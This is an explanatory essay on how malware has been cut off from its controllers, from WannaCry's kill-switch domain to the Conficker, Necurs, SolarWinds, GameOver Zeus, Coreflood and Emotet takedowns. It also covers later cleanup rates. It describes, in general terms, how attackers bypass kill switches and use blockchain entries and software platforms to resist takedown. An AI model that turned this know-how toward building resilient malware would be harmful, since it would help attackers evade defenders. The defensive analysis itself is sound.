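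French police also put the kill switch at risk when they seized two of the researchers' servers, apparently believing that the domain was spreading the worm, TechCrunch reports. Somebody also tried to take over the domain name. International Business Times' *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch* dates the attempt to two days after the registration and cites Hutchins's remark that it came from China. Taking the name and leaving it without a working server would have been enough to bring the worm back.

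Hutchins hesitated to hand the domain to a larger company because he feared this would make it harder for him to identify and warn infected organisations. But he and Hankins were exhausted, and Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days. Just after midnight on 16 May, they moved the domain to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites against such floods. Cloudflare provided the service for free. By July 2019, the kill switch had not failed once.

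### From connections to computers

Nearly all the estimates of how many computers the kill switch saved come from Kryptos Logic or its staff. The company ran the sinkhole, so it had the best data. It also sold security services, and its posts about WannaCry promoted some of them.

| Date in 2017 | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Internet addresses that contacted the sinkhole, without manual visits | 416,989 |
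| End of May | Internet addresses of likely victims | About 727,000 |
| End of May | Computers disrupted before the switch | A few hundred thousand |
| End of May | Infections and reinfections averted | 14 to 16 million |
| 15 June | Computers affected before the switch | 1 to 2 million |
| 15 June | Infection attempts blocked in the first month | Over 60 million |
| 15 June | Computers that those attempts could have affected | At least 10 to 15 million |
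| December | Infection attempts blocked since May | About 900 million |

"Averted" here means that the worm had broken into the computer and started running, but the kill switch made it exit before it encrypted anything.

To estimate the number of infected computers from connections to the domain, Kryptos Logic first removed traffic that didn't come from the worm. When Hutchins published his count on 20 May, he left out 604,102 addresses from which people had visited the domain by hand, more than he counted for the worm. The company then had to allow for networks in which hundreds of computers share one internet address. It assumed that an infected computer restarts one to three times a day and contacts the domain each time, so an address with hundreds of connections a day must have many computers behind it.

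Suppose one address sends 300 connections in a day. They could come from 100 computers that each restarted three times, or from 300 that each restarted once. But the worm didn't install itself on a computer where its check for the domain succeeded. That computer remained unpatched, and an infected neighbour could break into it repeatedly. Ten computers that the worm entered 30 times each would also produce 300 connections.

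Kryptos Logic estimated that the nearly 150,000 connections one organisation had produced by 25 May came from at least 15,000 computers and, in theory, as many as 150,000. Heavy reinfection could put the true number below even the lower estimate. Neino told Congress that the largest attack so far had hit a single American hospital, with about 275,000 attempts in two days. Many of those attempts surely involved the same machines.

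Some of the differences come from changes in wording. At the end of May the company wrote of 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections", which counts the same computer more than once. In June, at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2017), Neino gave a minimum of 10 to 15 million "unique systems", but the chairman described that figure as both unique and including reinfections. Neino's figure for the hours before the switch was also several times the company's estimate from May. He worked backwards from the speed at which the worm spread afterwards, because the sinkhole received no traffic until Hutchins registered the domain.

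The count of 727,000 addresses is the most reliable of these numbers, but it doesn't give the number of computers. The totals in the millions are rough guesses. None of these figures measures what would have happened without the kill switch, because every computer it spared would have attacked others, while more owners would have noticed the damage and patched or disconnected their machines. Kryptos Logic itself wrote that the 900 million attempts don't show how many separate computers the switch protected.

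### New names, and copies without the check

Hutchins warned on 13 May that nothing prevented the attackers from removing the check and trying again. The next altered copy appeared within about 36 hours of his registration, using a domain name that differed from the original in two letters. Matt Suiche, a security researcher who writes as msuiche, obtained a sample on Sunday 14 May. His *WannaCry* (msuiche, 2017) reports that he found the new name in less than a minute and that registering it stopped the worm on about 10,000 machines in 76 countries. He pointed the name at the same sinkhole as the original. On 15 May the security company Check Point registered another new name, which received about one connection a second, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017).

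Oddly, these copies still contained a kill switch. Kryptos Logic suspected that someone with basic skills had edited the original file, and pointed out that anyone who wanted to make money or cause damage could have removed the kill switch just as easily. It concluded that whoever released the copies must have meant researchers to find the new domain names.

On 14 May a copy of WannaCry without the check appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for testing. It could still spread, but the compressed archive that held the ransomware was damaged, so it couldn't encrypt anything. Suiche thought the damage was probably a mistake that the attackers would soon correct.

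More than two years later, Mackenzie found that this damaged copy had become the most common form of WannaCry. Between October and December 2018, Sophos's software blocked 5.1 million attempts to place the worm on its customers' computers. The attempts involved 12,481 different files, and the original file accounted for only 40 attempts. Mackenzie's team obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8% of the attempts. All 2,725 bypassed the kill switch and contained a damaged archive. The file from 14 May alone made up 29% of the attempts, and the next two most common files were variants of it.

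This is what one would expect once the kill switch was in place. The original exits wherever it can reach the domain, so it rarely spreads. Copies that ignore the domain spread well, but if they encrypt files, their victims notice at once and clean their computers. If they do no visible damage, they can spread for years without anyone looking for them. By Kryptos Logic's reading of the code, the worm attacks vulnerable computers whether or not they are already infected. This makes doubtful Mackenzie's suggestion that the damaged copies protected their hosts a little because the worm skips computers that already have it.

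The altered copies also make the sinkhole's counts less reliable. About half of the files that Mackenzie examined had the domain name removed or changed. The others still had code to contact the domain, but skipped or ignored the check on the result. These copies would presumably still connect to the sinkhole, which would record a prevented attack even though the worm kept running. Later totals, including Hankins's figure of about 60 million prevented attacks in June 2019, may therefore count copies that the kill switch didn't stop and that couldn't have encrypted anything anyway.

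### Routine, skill and luck

Newspapers called Hutchins an accidental hero, while Kryptos Logic objected that registering the domain "was no accident". Both descriptions are partly right. Hutchins registered such names for a living and already had servers ready to receive the traffic. Grooten argues that somebody was bound to register this one and that Hutchins was just the first. But the worm had been spreading across Europe and Asia for more than six hours before he registered the name, and another researcher might have taken longer. He registered it at ten in the morning on the US East Coast, early in the working day, and one member of Congress said the registration helped keep US losses light.

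Keeping the domain working took more skill than registering it. Hutchins tested the sample instead of trusting either reading of the code, and he and Hankins kept the server running through repeated attacks. They also gave the IP addresses of infected computers to the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

The defenders were lucky that WannaCry contained this check, because most worms have nothing like it. "We're not getting a kill switch this time," Hankins told TechCrunch in 2019, when Microsoft patched BlueKeep, another Windows flaw that a worm could exploit.

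The defenders were also lucky that WannaCry's authors seem to have done little to get around the kill switch. Conficker's author kept rewriting the worm while the Working Group was blocking its domain names. WannaCry's authors had a much easier task, since one method Mackenzie describes gets past the check by changing only two bytes. But the altered copies that researchers examined appear to have been made by other people, who edited the finished program rather than rebuilding it from its source code. Kryptos Logic wrote at the end of May that the authors had "all but abandoned the attack".

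## Which other malware has been cut off this way, and which has escaped?

Conficker shared a common weakness with several botnets before and after it, which also computed lists of domain names that researchers could predict. Few programs stop, as WannaCry did, when a stranger registers a particular domain name. Other malware depends on a domain the attacker already owns, on other infected computers, or on an account with a large internet company, and some depends on nothing outside the infected computer.

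### Srizbi and the price of a domain name

In 2008 Srizbi was the largest source of spam on the internet. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) attributes about 40% of the world's spam to it and estimates its size at 500,000 computers, but *Understanding the World’s Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) gives a figure of 210,000 to 275,000 active computers a day in April 2008.

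Researchers estimated the size of the Srizbi botnet by comparing the spam that reached two unrelated places, a company in Tokyo and the University of Wisconsin. For example, if the company received spam from 100 infected computers in a day, the university received it from 200, and 80 computers appeared in both records, then the company's records included 40% of the computers in the university's. If Srizbi picks its recipients at random, the company's records presumably include 40% of all the infected computers too, so there are about 250. The estimate is too low if the same computers tend to send spam to both places.

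Srizbi's command servers were at McColo, a hosting company that kept its customers online regardless of complaints. On 11 November 2008, McColo's internet providers disconnected it. The infected computers then fell back on a domain generation algorithm, which produced four names every 72 hours, according to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (Krebs, 2009). FireEye worked out the algorithm and bought the names before the operators could.

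After about two weeks the company decided it couldn't afford to go on. The next day, 25 November, buyers whom Krebs could describe only as "unknown individuals" registered the current names and pointed them at new servers in Estonia.

FireEye's total bill is unclear. Four names every three days comes to about 20 in two weeks, but *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008) quotes Fengmin Gong of FireEye as speaking of "a couple hundred domains". FireEye may have bought names months ahead, or different copies of Srizbi may have computed different lists. At the $10.69 that Hutchins later paid for WannaCry's domain, four names every three days would cost about $5,200 a year, and two hundred names a fortnight would cost about $56,000. Either sum is modest for an industry, but FireEye was paying alone and didn't know when it could stop.

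People in the security community came to call the episode a fiasco, and Krebs reports that wanting to avoid a repeat shaped the response to Conficker. But the operators gained less from the lapse than this suggests. About 100,000 infected machines could reach the Estonian servers, which went offline too after about 13 hours. One server in Frankfurt stayed up longer. According to Keizer, the servers immediately updated the machines they reached to a new version of Srizbi with the Estonian addresses written into it, which tied those machines to servers the operators were about to lose.

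Srizbi never regained its old size in Mori and colleagues' records. The Tokyo company received 11.3 million messages from it in June 2008 and fewer than 250,000 in March 2009. eWeek credits an update to Microsoft's malware removal tool with ending the comeback, and reports that the people behind Srizbi had moved on to another botnet, Xarvester. Spammers used other botnets, and by April 2009 total spam at a Japanese research network was almost back to its earlier level.

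Gong said at the time that registering the names "was just a way to buy us time" for cleaning the infected computers. A few days after McColo was shut down, a Swedish provider briefly reconnected it. That was long enough for the operators of Rustock, another spam botnet with its servers at McColo, to instruct some of their machines to use a server in Russia.

### Necurs and six million names in advance

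By 2020 defenders could handle a far longer list. The Necurs botnet sent spam and delivered other criminals' malware. Microsoft counted more than nine million victims since 2012. On 10 March 2020 the company announced that it had disrupted Necurs with Bitsight, a security company, and the Shadowserver Foundation, which had also helped fight Conficker.

Researchers had reverse-engineered Necurs's algorithms and seeds, so they could compute the domain names it would generate over the next 25 months. Shadowserver's *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet* gives the number of names under each ending, which add up to 6,144,000, or about 8,000 a day. Registering them all at $10.69 each would have cost about $66 million. Microsoft instead reported them to the registries, which could withhold them.

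To stop Necurs, five US registries acted under a court order that Microsoft had obtained against unnamed defendants. Another 22, which run country-code domains, acted voluntarily at Shadowserver's request. Nobody involved had to know who ran Necurs. The registries received two years' worth of domain names at once, whereas the Conficker Working Group had at first sent daily lists.

The defenders still wanted to count the infected computers, so they registered a small share of the names and pointed them at sinkholes. They chose the names so that every infected machine would try at least one of them a day. Shadowserver expected this to take about a thousand names a year, out of nearly three million. In the first days, the sinkholes received traffic from around 155,000 internet addresses daily.

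Necurs may not have been cut off completely. It used 43 domain endings, and one of them, .bit, had no registry that could withhold names, because its records are on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Defenders could buy .bit names like anyone else, but nobody could reserve them in bulk. Fewer than 1.5% of Necurs's names ended in .bit, though a single one could have been enough for its operators to reach the infected computers.

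Daily Necurs infections had already been falling since 2016 and 2017, and Shadowserver thought another botnet, Emotet, might have overtaken it as a way to deliver malware. If little was heard of Necurs afterwards, blocking its domain names is probably only part of the reason. The precomputed list of domain names ran out in about April 2022, and anyone who wanted to keep the infected machines isolated after that had to compute a new one.

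### The SolarWinds backdoor and its single domain

Five days after the WannaCry outbreak, DomainTools, a company that tracks domain registrations, wrote in *WannaCry* (2017) that other malware was unlikely to contain a similar kill switch, because so many victims could reach the domain that repeating the method would be unwise. Three and a half years later, defenders found a kill switch in a much more sophisticated program.

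SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, which large organisations use to monitor their networks. In spring 2020 intruders hid a backdoor in Orion's updates. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reports that nearly 18,000 customers may have received it. The backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, arrived with the update and, unlike a worm, did not copy itself to other computers.

Every copy looked up names under one domain that the attackers had already registered. Defenders therefore couldn't buy it, the way Hutchins had bought WannaCry's, and needed help from GoDaddy, the registrar. FireEye published its analysis on 13 December 2020. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and its partners took over the domain on 15 December.

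The switch worked differently from WannaCry's. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, describe the sequence.

1. The backdoor looks up a name under the attackers' domain. The name contains a coded identifier for the victim.
2. The attackers' name server returns a numerical address. The backdoor compares this address with ranges listed in its own code.
3. Addresses in some ranges mean that it should keep waiting. Others prepare it to take detailed orders from a second server, and others tell it to shut down.
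4. If it shuts down, it records this in a settings file and does not run again unless somebody changes the file.

Whoever controlled the domain could therefore switch the backdoor off by returning the right address. A copy of SUNBURST needed to receive that address only once, whereas WannaCry repeated its check every time it started. While waiting for commands, SUNBURST looked up the domain again after a random delay of up to nine hours, so most computers that were switched on would have received the address within a day.

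The attackers could use this feature themselves to retire the backdoor on computers that didn't interest them, or after finishing their work. Eckels and colleagues think the attackers probably also chose some of the shutdown ranges to avoid discovery by security researchers. If the sandbox theory of WannaCry is right, defenders in both cases triggered a feature meant to hide the program from analysts. Malware authors still want to hide from analysts, so DomainTools may have ruled out a repeat too soon.

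As with WannaCry, security products that blocked the domain now kept computers from reaching the kill switch. Cisco Talos removed the domain from its blocklist on 16 December.

The switch came in December, but in Unit 42's records, lookups of the domain had begun in April and peaked in July. FireEye told KrebsOnSecurity that the attackers had moved quickly to set up other ways into their victims' networks, which the switch could not close. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) adds that the attackers routinely removed their backdoors once they had ordinary remote access. The switch was therefore least likely to help the victims they cared about most.

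When the defenders took the domain, FireEye knew the attackers only by a placeholder name, UNC2452. Four months later, on 15 April 2021, the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) named Russia's foreign intelligence service as the attacker.

### GameOver Zeus and a peer-to-peer network that defenders could enter

GameOver Zeus was a botnet that criminals used to steal millions of dollars from businesses and consumers. Like Conficker C, it combined generated domain names with a peer-to-peer network.

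In late May 2014, police forces and security companies from several countries attacked both routes at once. CrowdStrike, one of the companies, describes three steps. Researchers computed the domain names and sinkholed them, using one list for the Russian ending .ru and another for the rest. They also sent the infected computers a list of peers that kept the operators from introducing new ones. As the computers passed this list along, more and more of them lost contact with the operators and connected to the defenders' sinkhole. The third step was to take the operators' own servers offline.

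Each computer in GameOver Zeus kept a list of other infected computers and accepted additions from its peers, so defenders could join the network and spread false entries. This had not been possible against Conficker, whose C version kept no such list.

The operators fought back during the weekend of the operation but failed. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) announced that more than 300,000 computers had been "freed from the botnet", meaning that the operators had lost control of them, but the malware was still on them. CRN's *DOJ* reports 200,407 infected systems in early June and 137,863 on 7 July, a fall of 31%.

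GameOver Zeus had also been delivering the ransomware Cryptolocker, which stopped working by the Saturday. Cryptolocker had to fetch an encryption key from a server before it could lock a victim's files, so closing its channel to the server prevented new damage, as a kill switch would have done. This design is unusually favourable to defenders. Ransomware that carries its own key, as WannaCry did, can encrypt files without contacting a server.

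Investigators already had a suspect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* announced both the disruption and criminal charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, an administrator of the botnet. None of the three technical steps required knowing who he was, and he remained out of reach in Russia.

The operators of Gameover Zeus didn't regain their old network, but within six weeks criminals were trying to build another. Krebs (2014) reported the attempt on 10 July in *Crooks Seek Revival of 'Gameover Zeus' Botnet*. The new version shared about 90% of the old code and had no peer-to-peer layer. Its operators had to infect computers afresh, which is slower than recovering the ones they had lost.

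### NotPetya, which needed nothing from outside

NotPetya broke out on 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry. It used the same leaked attack tool, EternalBlue, and also collected passwords from infected computers to log in to others on the same network. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

Defenders looked for another kill-switch domain in NotPetya and found none. The malware did exit if a particular file already existed on the computer. An administrator could create this file in advance, but that protected only one machine, and nobody could protect a million computers remotely.

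NotPetya arrived through the update server of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Shutting down that server in time could have prevented many infections, but a copy already inside a company's network could spread there without it. Ukrainian police seized the program maker's servers on 4 July, a week after the outbreak.

On the first day of the NotPetya attack, a German email provider closed the address that victims were supposed to write to after paying. The program itself never used this address, so it went on encrypting. Cutting an outside link helps defenders only if the program changes its behaviour as a result. The British and American governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military in February 2018, long after the damage was done.

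### Worms that live on software platforms

Some newer malware replaces domain names with accounts on services its victims use every day. Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, spread through npm, the public store where JavaScript programmers download packages of ready-made code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for login credentials. If it found npm credentials, it used them to publish infected versions of the programmer's own packages. It placed stolen secrets in public folders on GitHub, a code-hosting service.

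GitHub also runs npm, so one company could remove the infected packages and block further uploads without asking dozens of registries or knowing who had written the worm. But Shai-Hulud used its victims' accounts, so closing an attacker's account would have achieved little, and GitHub couldn't permanently close the accounts of legitimate programmers. The victims had to replace their stolen credentials, and any they overlooked could start the worm again.

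A second version followed in November 2025. If it could use neither GitHub nor npm, it tried to delete the user's files, which is the reverse of a kill switch. A platform that cut off the worm on every infected computer at once might have triggered this deletion on all of them. With WannaCry, the risk of a defender setting off the damage had been only theoretical.

Relying on platforms like GitHub appeals to attackers partly because companies can't easily block them. A network administrator can block an obscure domain without anyone noticing, but blocking GitHub would stop the company's programmers from working. Other hosted services are also hard to block, including the language models that some recent malware calls.

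### Addresses on a public blockchain

Necurs's .bit names were an early sign of a harder problem, which is malware that finds its command server through a public blockchain. Anyone can pay a small fee to add an entry to the blockchain, and nobody can remove it afterwards. An attacker can write a command server's address into an entry so that infected computers can read it and connect.

GlassWorm, which researchers found in October 2025 in add-ons for programmers' code editors, used the Solana blockchain in this way and had a backup in a Google Calendar event. Kimwolf, a botnet of more than a million devices, many of them Android television boxes, began using a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain late in 2025, after defenders had taken down its ordinary domain names several times.

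When malware reads its server's address from a blockchain, defenders have no organisation to ask for help. No registry can withhold the entry, no registrar can transfer it, and there is nobody for a court order to bind. Defenders also cannot claim the entry before the attacker does, because only the holder of a private key can change it. Conficker used a private key to protect the programs its author sent, whereas this malware uses one to protect the address the programs come from.

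Defenders can still attack the rest of the channel. The entry contains only the address of a server, which its hosting company can switch off. Infected computers usually read the blockchain through gateway servers that companies run for ordinary users, and a network that doesn't need these gateways can block them. Researchers can read the entries too, so they can find a new command server as soon as the infected machines can.

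But when a botnet finds its server through a blockchain entry, a hosting company that closes the server interrupts the botnet only until the author rents another and writes the new address to the blockchain. The same infected computers then find the new server, whereas they can't reuse a domain name once a registry withholds it. Defenders can keep interrupting the botnet, but to separate it from its author they also have to clean the computers or arrest the person with the key.

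### Why kill switches seem more common than they are

WannaCry's kill switch is famous because it worked, and because a young researcher ending an outbreak for ten dollars makes a memorable story. People usually don't write about searches that find no kill switch. NotPetya is an exception because it caused so much damage that people wrote about everything they had tried.

News coverage can make usable kill switches seem much more common than they are. Suppose that 100 outbreaks occur and four contain a switch that defenders can use. Newspapers explain how all four ended, but do so for only 12 of the other 96. A reader who knows of only those 16 outbreaks would believe that a quarter had a switch, although the true share is 4%. These numbers are invented, but the same bias would arise whenever newspapers covered a larger share of the outbreaks with a switch than of those without one.

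A fair estimate of how often malware is cut off this way would need a list of outbreaks compiled without regard to how they ended. The 43 malware families and variants that Plohmann and colleagues studied are not such a list, because the researchers chose programs that generated domain names. Their study does show that predictable domain names are a common weakness.

The timing of announcements adds to the bias. Shadowserver described the Necurs operation when its sinkholes had been collecting data for only a few days. The Justice Department announced that 300,000 computers had been freed on the Monday after the operation, before anyone could know whether the criminals would return. Organisations announce a takedown when it looks most successful, and a botnet's slow recovery months later rarely gets the same attention.

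People also overlook small successes. Hardly anyone outside his field noticed the malware domains that Hutchins registered before WannaCry. The famous cases therefore make kill switches look more common than they are, while ordinary sinkholes may do more good than their publicity suggests. Srizbi's reputation is similarly distorted, because the night its operators took back its domain names is better known than the months in which the botnet failed to recover.

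### Who can cut each dependency

Defenders most need to know how many organisations must cooperate and whether the malware's author can restore contact with computers already infected. The table shows both for each dependency.

| What the malware depends on | Example | Who can cut it | How easily the author can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers at one hosting company | Srizbi and Rustock before November 2008 | The hosting company or its internet providers | Easily, if the malware has a fallback or the servers come back even briefly |
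| A predictable list of domain names | Srizbi's fallback, Conficker A and B, Necurs | Registries, or anyone who can pay for the names | With a single name that defenders miss |
| An unregistered domain that makes the program stop | WannaCry | Whoever registers it first and keeps a server running | Easily in a new version, but not in copies already released |
| A domain that the attacker already owns | SolarWinds backdoor | The registrar or registry | With difficulty, unless the attacker has already set up another way in |
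| Peers that accept addresses from one another | GameOver Zeus | Researchers who can join the network, with police or hosting companies to remove the servers | With difficulty; the author has to infect computers again |
| Accounts on a software platform | Shai-Hulud | The platform | Easily, as long as the author can steal or open other accounts |
| A server address on a public blockchain | GlassWorm, Kimwolf | Nobody can remove the entry, but a hosting company can close the server | Very easily, by writing a new address |
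| Nothing outside the victim's network | NotPetya after it arrived | Nobody from a distance | The author has nothing to replace |

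## What happens to the computers that stay infected?

Cutting a botnet off from its controller leaves the malware on every infected computer. The program keeps running and looking up its domain names, and the weakness that let it in usually remains. Conficker made repair harder by turning off Windows updates, disabling popular antivirus products and blocking the websites of security companies. Infected computers therefore also missed later patches for unrelated flaws that other malware could use.

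The more slowly owners clean their computers, the longer defenders have to hold the domain names. The speed of cleanup is hard to measure for most botnets, because operators infect new machines while owners repair old ones. Conficker is an exception, because its author abandoned it early and the sinkholes kept recording for years.

### Six years of Conficker logs

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare cleanup in 62 countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period.

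The logs contain internet addresses, and the number of addresses can differ from the number of infected computers. Suppose two countries each have 100 infected computers that are always on. In the first, as in the Netherlands, providers let customers keep an address for months. In the second, as in Germany, customers get a new one about every 24 hours. After a week, the sinkhole has recorded 100 addresses from the first country and about 700 from the second. In any hour, though, it records about 100 from each.

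Asghari and colleagues therefore worked in four steps.

1. They looked up the country and network of each address at the time it contacted the sinkhole.
2. They counted the different addresses in each hour and took the average. This misses computers that are switched off, but the same undercount in every year doesn't affect the rate of decline.
3. They discarded the 10% of weekly values furthest from the typical value for the surrounding two months. Most of these came from sinkhole outages, which usually lasted a few hours but in one case several weeks.
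4. They divided the result by the country's number of broadband subscribers.

They left out India, where whole providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the counts fluctuated for months, probably because of national filtering.

They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country's figures. The first part is logistic growth, in which the worm spreads faster and faster until it runs short of vulnerable computers and levels off. After the peak, the number falls by a constant percentage each week:

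infected computers after t weeks = number at the peak × e^(−γt)

Here γ is the decay rate. The curve explained at least 95% of the variation over time in each of the 62 countries. Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the registries began blocking names. The blocking kept the worm's author from reaching infected computers, but it didn't stop the worm from spreading to new ones.

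The median decay rate was 0.009 a week. Over 52 weeks that leaves e^(−0.468), or 63%, of the infected machines, a decline of 37% a year. If the decline continued at a steady rate, cleanup would take this long:

| Yearly decline | Half the machines clean | 99% of the machines clean |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (slow countries) | 2.7 years | 18 years |
| 37% (median) | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| 50% (fast countries) | 1 year | 7 years |

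Even these figures may overstate how much owners did to remove the worm. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, the systems it mostly infected. If owners of infected computers had only replaced them at the average rate, the worm would have disappeared faster than it did. The remaining victims evidently replaced their computers later than most people.

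### Did national cleanup centres help?

Several governments and industry bodies had set up centres to speed up the cleanup of infected computers. These centres collect sinkhole records and pass them to internet providers, who warn their customers. The centres also offer removal tools or a telephone helpline. Asghari and colleagues identified centres in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and also included Finland, which had run a similar system since 2005.

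These countries cleaned up no faster than the others. A test of the difference in decay rates gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up by chance more than half the time if the centres had no effect. With only seven countries in the group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. But a large effect should still have been visible.

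Participants in the German and Dutch centres said they had sent the Conficker sinkhole records to providers. The providers may have done little with them, since warning customers costs money and a botnet without a controller looks harmless. Two North American providers that did warn their customers reported that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon infected again. The only hint of success comes from the Netherlands, where home internet providers' share of the country's infected machines fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013. Their customers therefore cleaned up faster than Dutch companies and institutions did.

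Wealth and software habits mattered more, at least for how far the worm spread. A country's level of computing development and its share of unlicensed software together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections per XP or Vista user. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off updates because they fear Microsoft will disable their copy. The study's conclusion extends this finding to cleanup, but the regression covers only the height of the peak.

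The providers' view that a sinkholed botnet is harmless looks doubtful. Asghari and colleagues also compared six weeks of Conficker logs from the end of 2014 with those of GameOver Zeus, a botnet that criminals used for bank theft. About 284,000 addresses appeared in both, or 15% of all the GameOver Zeus addresses. Some of this overlap comes from different computers that shared an address or used it at different times. Comparing the logs day by day reduces the second problem, and the overlap was still 6%. Conficker was rare enough among broadband customers that even 6% is far more than chance would produce.

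### Later counts

According to the Conficker Working Group's archive, more than seven million systems were infected in late October 2009. By February 2014, Jisc (2014), which runs the British universities' network, had stopped monitoring for the worm because the monitoring produced only a handful of alerts a day. The worm was still common elsewhere. In October 2015, DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80* (2015) reported over 700,000 infected addresses and noted that traffic to the sinkholes had largely levelled off. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* cites a Working Group estimate of over 600,000 from about the same time.

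Both figures fit the median decay rate fairly well, since a million machines declining by 37% a year would fall to 630,000 after one year. Few counts were published after that. If the decline continued at that rate, a few thousand infected machines would remain in 2026, or a few tens of thousands at the slower rate of 23%. These are only extrapolations, and the levelling-off in 2015 suggests that the last machines may disappear more slowly.

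WannaCry's kill-switch domain was also still receiving heavy traffic long after the outbreak. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* reports figures that Jamie Hankins published in December 2018. In one day, 220,648 addresses contacted the domain, and in a week almost 640,000 did. Jeffrey's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* attributes nearly half the traffic to China, Indonesia and Vietnam, and 1.35% to the United States.

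Most of these computers probably do not have ransomware lying dormant until the domain fails. Both articles say they do, but a copy that reaches the domain exits without installing itself. Kryptos Logic had already concluded in May 2017 that most contacts came from new break-ins into unpatched computers rather than from restarts of old infections. If the domain failed, the next break-in could encrypt a computer's files, unless it came from one of the many altered copies that cannot encrypt anything. The owners could have removed this danger by installing a patch that was by then 21 months old.

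### The cost of holding names

The cost of holding domain names doesn't fall as computers are cleaned. Conficker A and B together generated 182,500 names a year, and defenders needed all of them however many machines were looking them up. At the $10.69 that Hutchins paid for WannaCry's domain, the names would cost about $2 million a year. That is 39 cents per infected machine when there are five million, but $39 when 50,000 are left. Conficker C generated more than 18 million names a year, which only registries could afford to hold. Even registries have to keep holding them for a decade or more, while staff leave and other threats seem more urgent.

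Letting a sinkhole's domain name or address lapse is most dangerous when the malware, unlike Conficker, doesn't check digital signatures. Anyone who acquires the name or address can then take over the infected computers.

Asghari and colleagues recommend that anti-botnet programmes help pay for sinkholes over the long term. They also favour installing security updates by default, including on unlicensed copies of Windows, because most people whose computers still have Conficker will never respond to a warning. The other way to speed up the cleanup is to remove the malware remotely. Conficker's signature check ruled this out, but other malware has had weaker protection.

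### Coreflood: a stop command and written consent

Coreflood recorded what people typed, including bank passwords, and had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. In April 2011 the US government sued 13 unidentified defendants, seized five command servers and 29 domain names, and put its own server in their place.

The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* explains that Coreflood went on collecting passwords even if that server did not answer. The government therefore obtained a restraining order that let it answer infected computers in the United States with a command to stop. This worked because Coreflood was old and did not check who had sent a command, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011).

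The command stopped Coreflood only temporarily, so the server had to keep sending the command. But while Coreflood was stopped, its operators couldn't replace it with new versions, which gave antivirus companies time to update their software to detect the existing ones. The FBI also gave lists of infected addresses to about 25 large internet providers. One hospital network found Coreflood on 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without also having to fight ongoing data theft. Owners could opt out of the order if they wanted to keep Coreflood running.

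The US Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* reports that the Coreflood botnet shrank by nearly 90% in the United States within weeks, and eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs* later put the decline at 95%. Conficker shrank far more slowly, by 37% a year. The Coreflood figures may exaggerate the cleanup, because the government counted requests reaching its server, and a program that has been told to stop presumably sends none until it restarts.

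Permanent removal was a separate step that required the victims' permission. The FBI sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 victims who had agreed in writing, and none of them reported any harm, according to Krebs on Security (2011). That is nearly 800 commands per victim on average, so most of the victims must have been organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reports that the FBI did not ask the court for authority to uninstall Coreflood everywhere, saying that the botnet was already much smaller.

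In June the FBI asked to close the server because maintaining it took too much staff time. Coreflood would then start running again on the computers that still had it, but the government kept the domain names, so its operators could not collect the data it stole.

### Emotet: removal on a date set in advance

Emotet spread by email and sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers. US investigators counted more than 1.6 million infected computers over roughly the previous nine months.

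German federal police then used Emotet's update system to send infected computers a replacement file. The new version could contact only a police server, and it uninstalled itself on 25 April 2021. The delay left three months to warn owners, which mattered because the file removed only Emotet, not any other malware that Emotet had brought in. German police acted within a criminal investigation led by prosecutors in Frankfurt. American computers downloaded the file too, but according to US court papers, foreign police, not the FBI, had placed it on a server abroad.

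Emotet came back in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers that TrickBot had already infected. The removal had worked, since Emotet's operators could not reclaim their old botnet, but it did not stop them from building a new one.

### PlugX: seven dollars for an abandoned botnet

Chinese state-linked groups have used PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, since at least 2008. A version from around 2020 spreads between computers by copying itself to USB flash drives. According to SecurityWeek, it spread so widely that its operators probably gave up managing it. They abandoned the IP address of its command server, and Sekoia, a French security company, acquired that address for $7 in September 2023.

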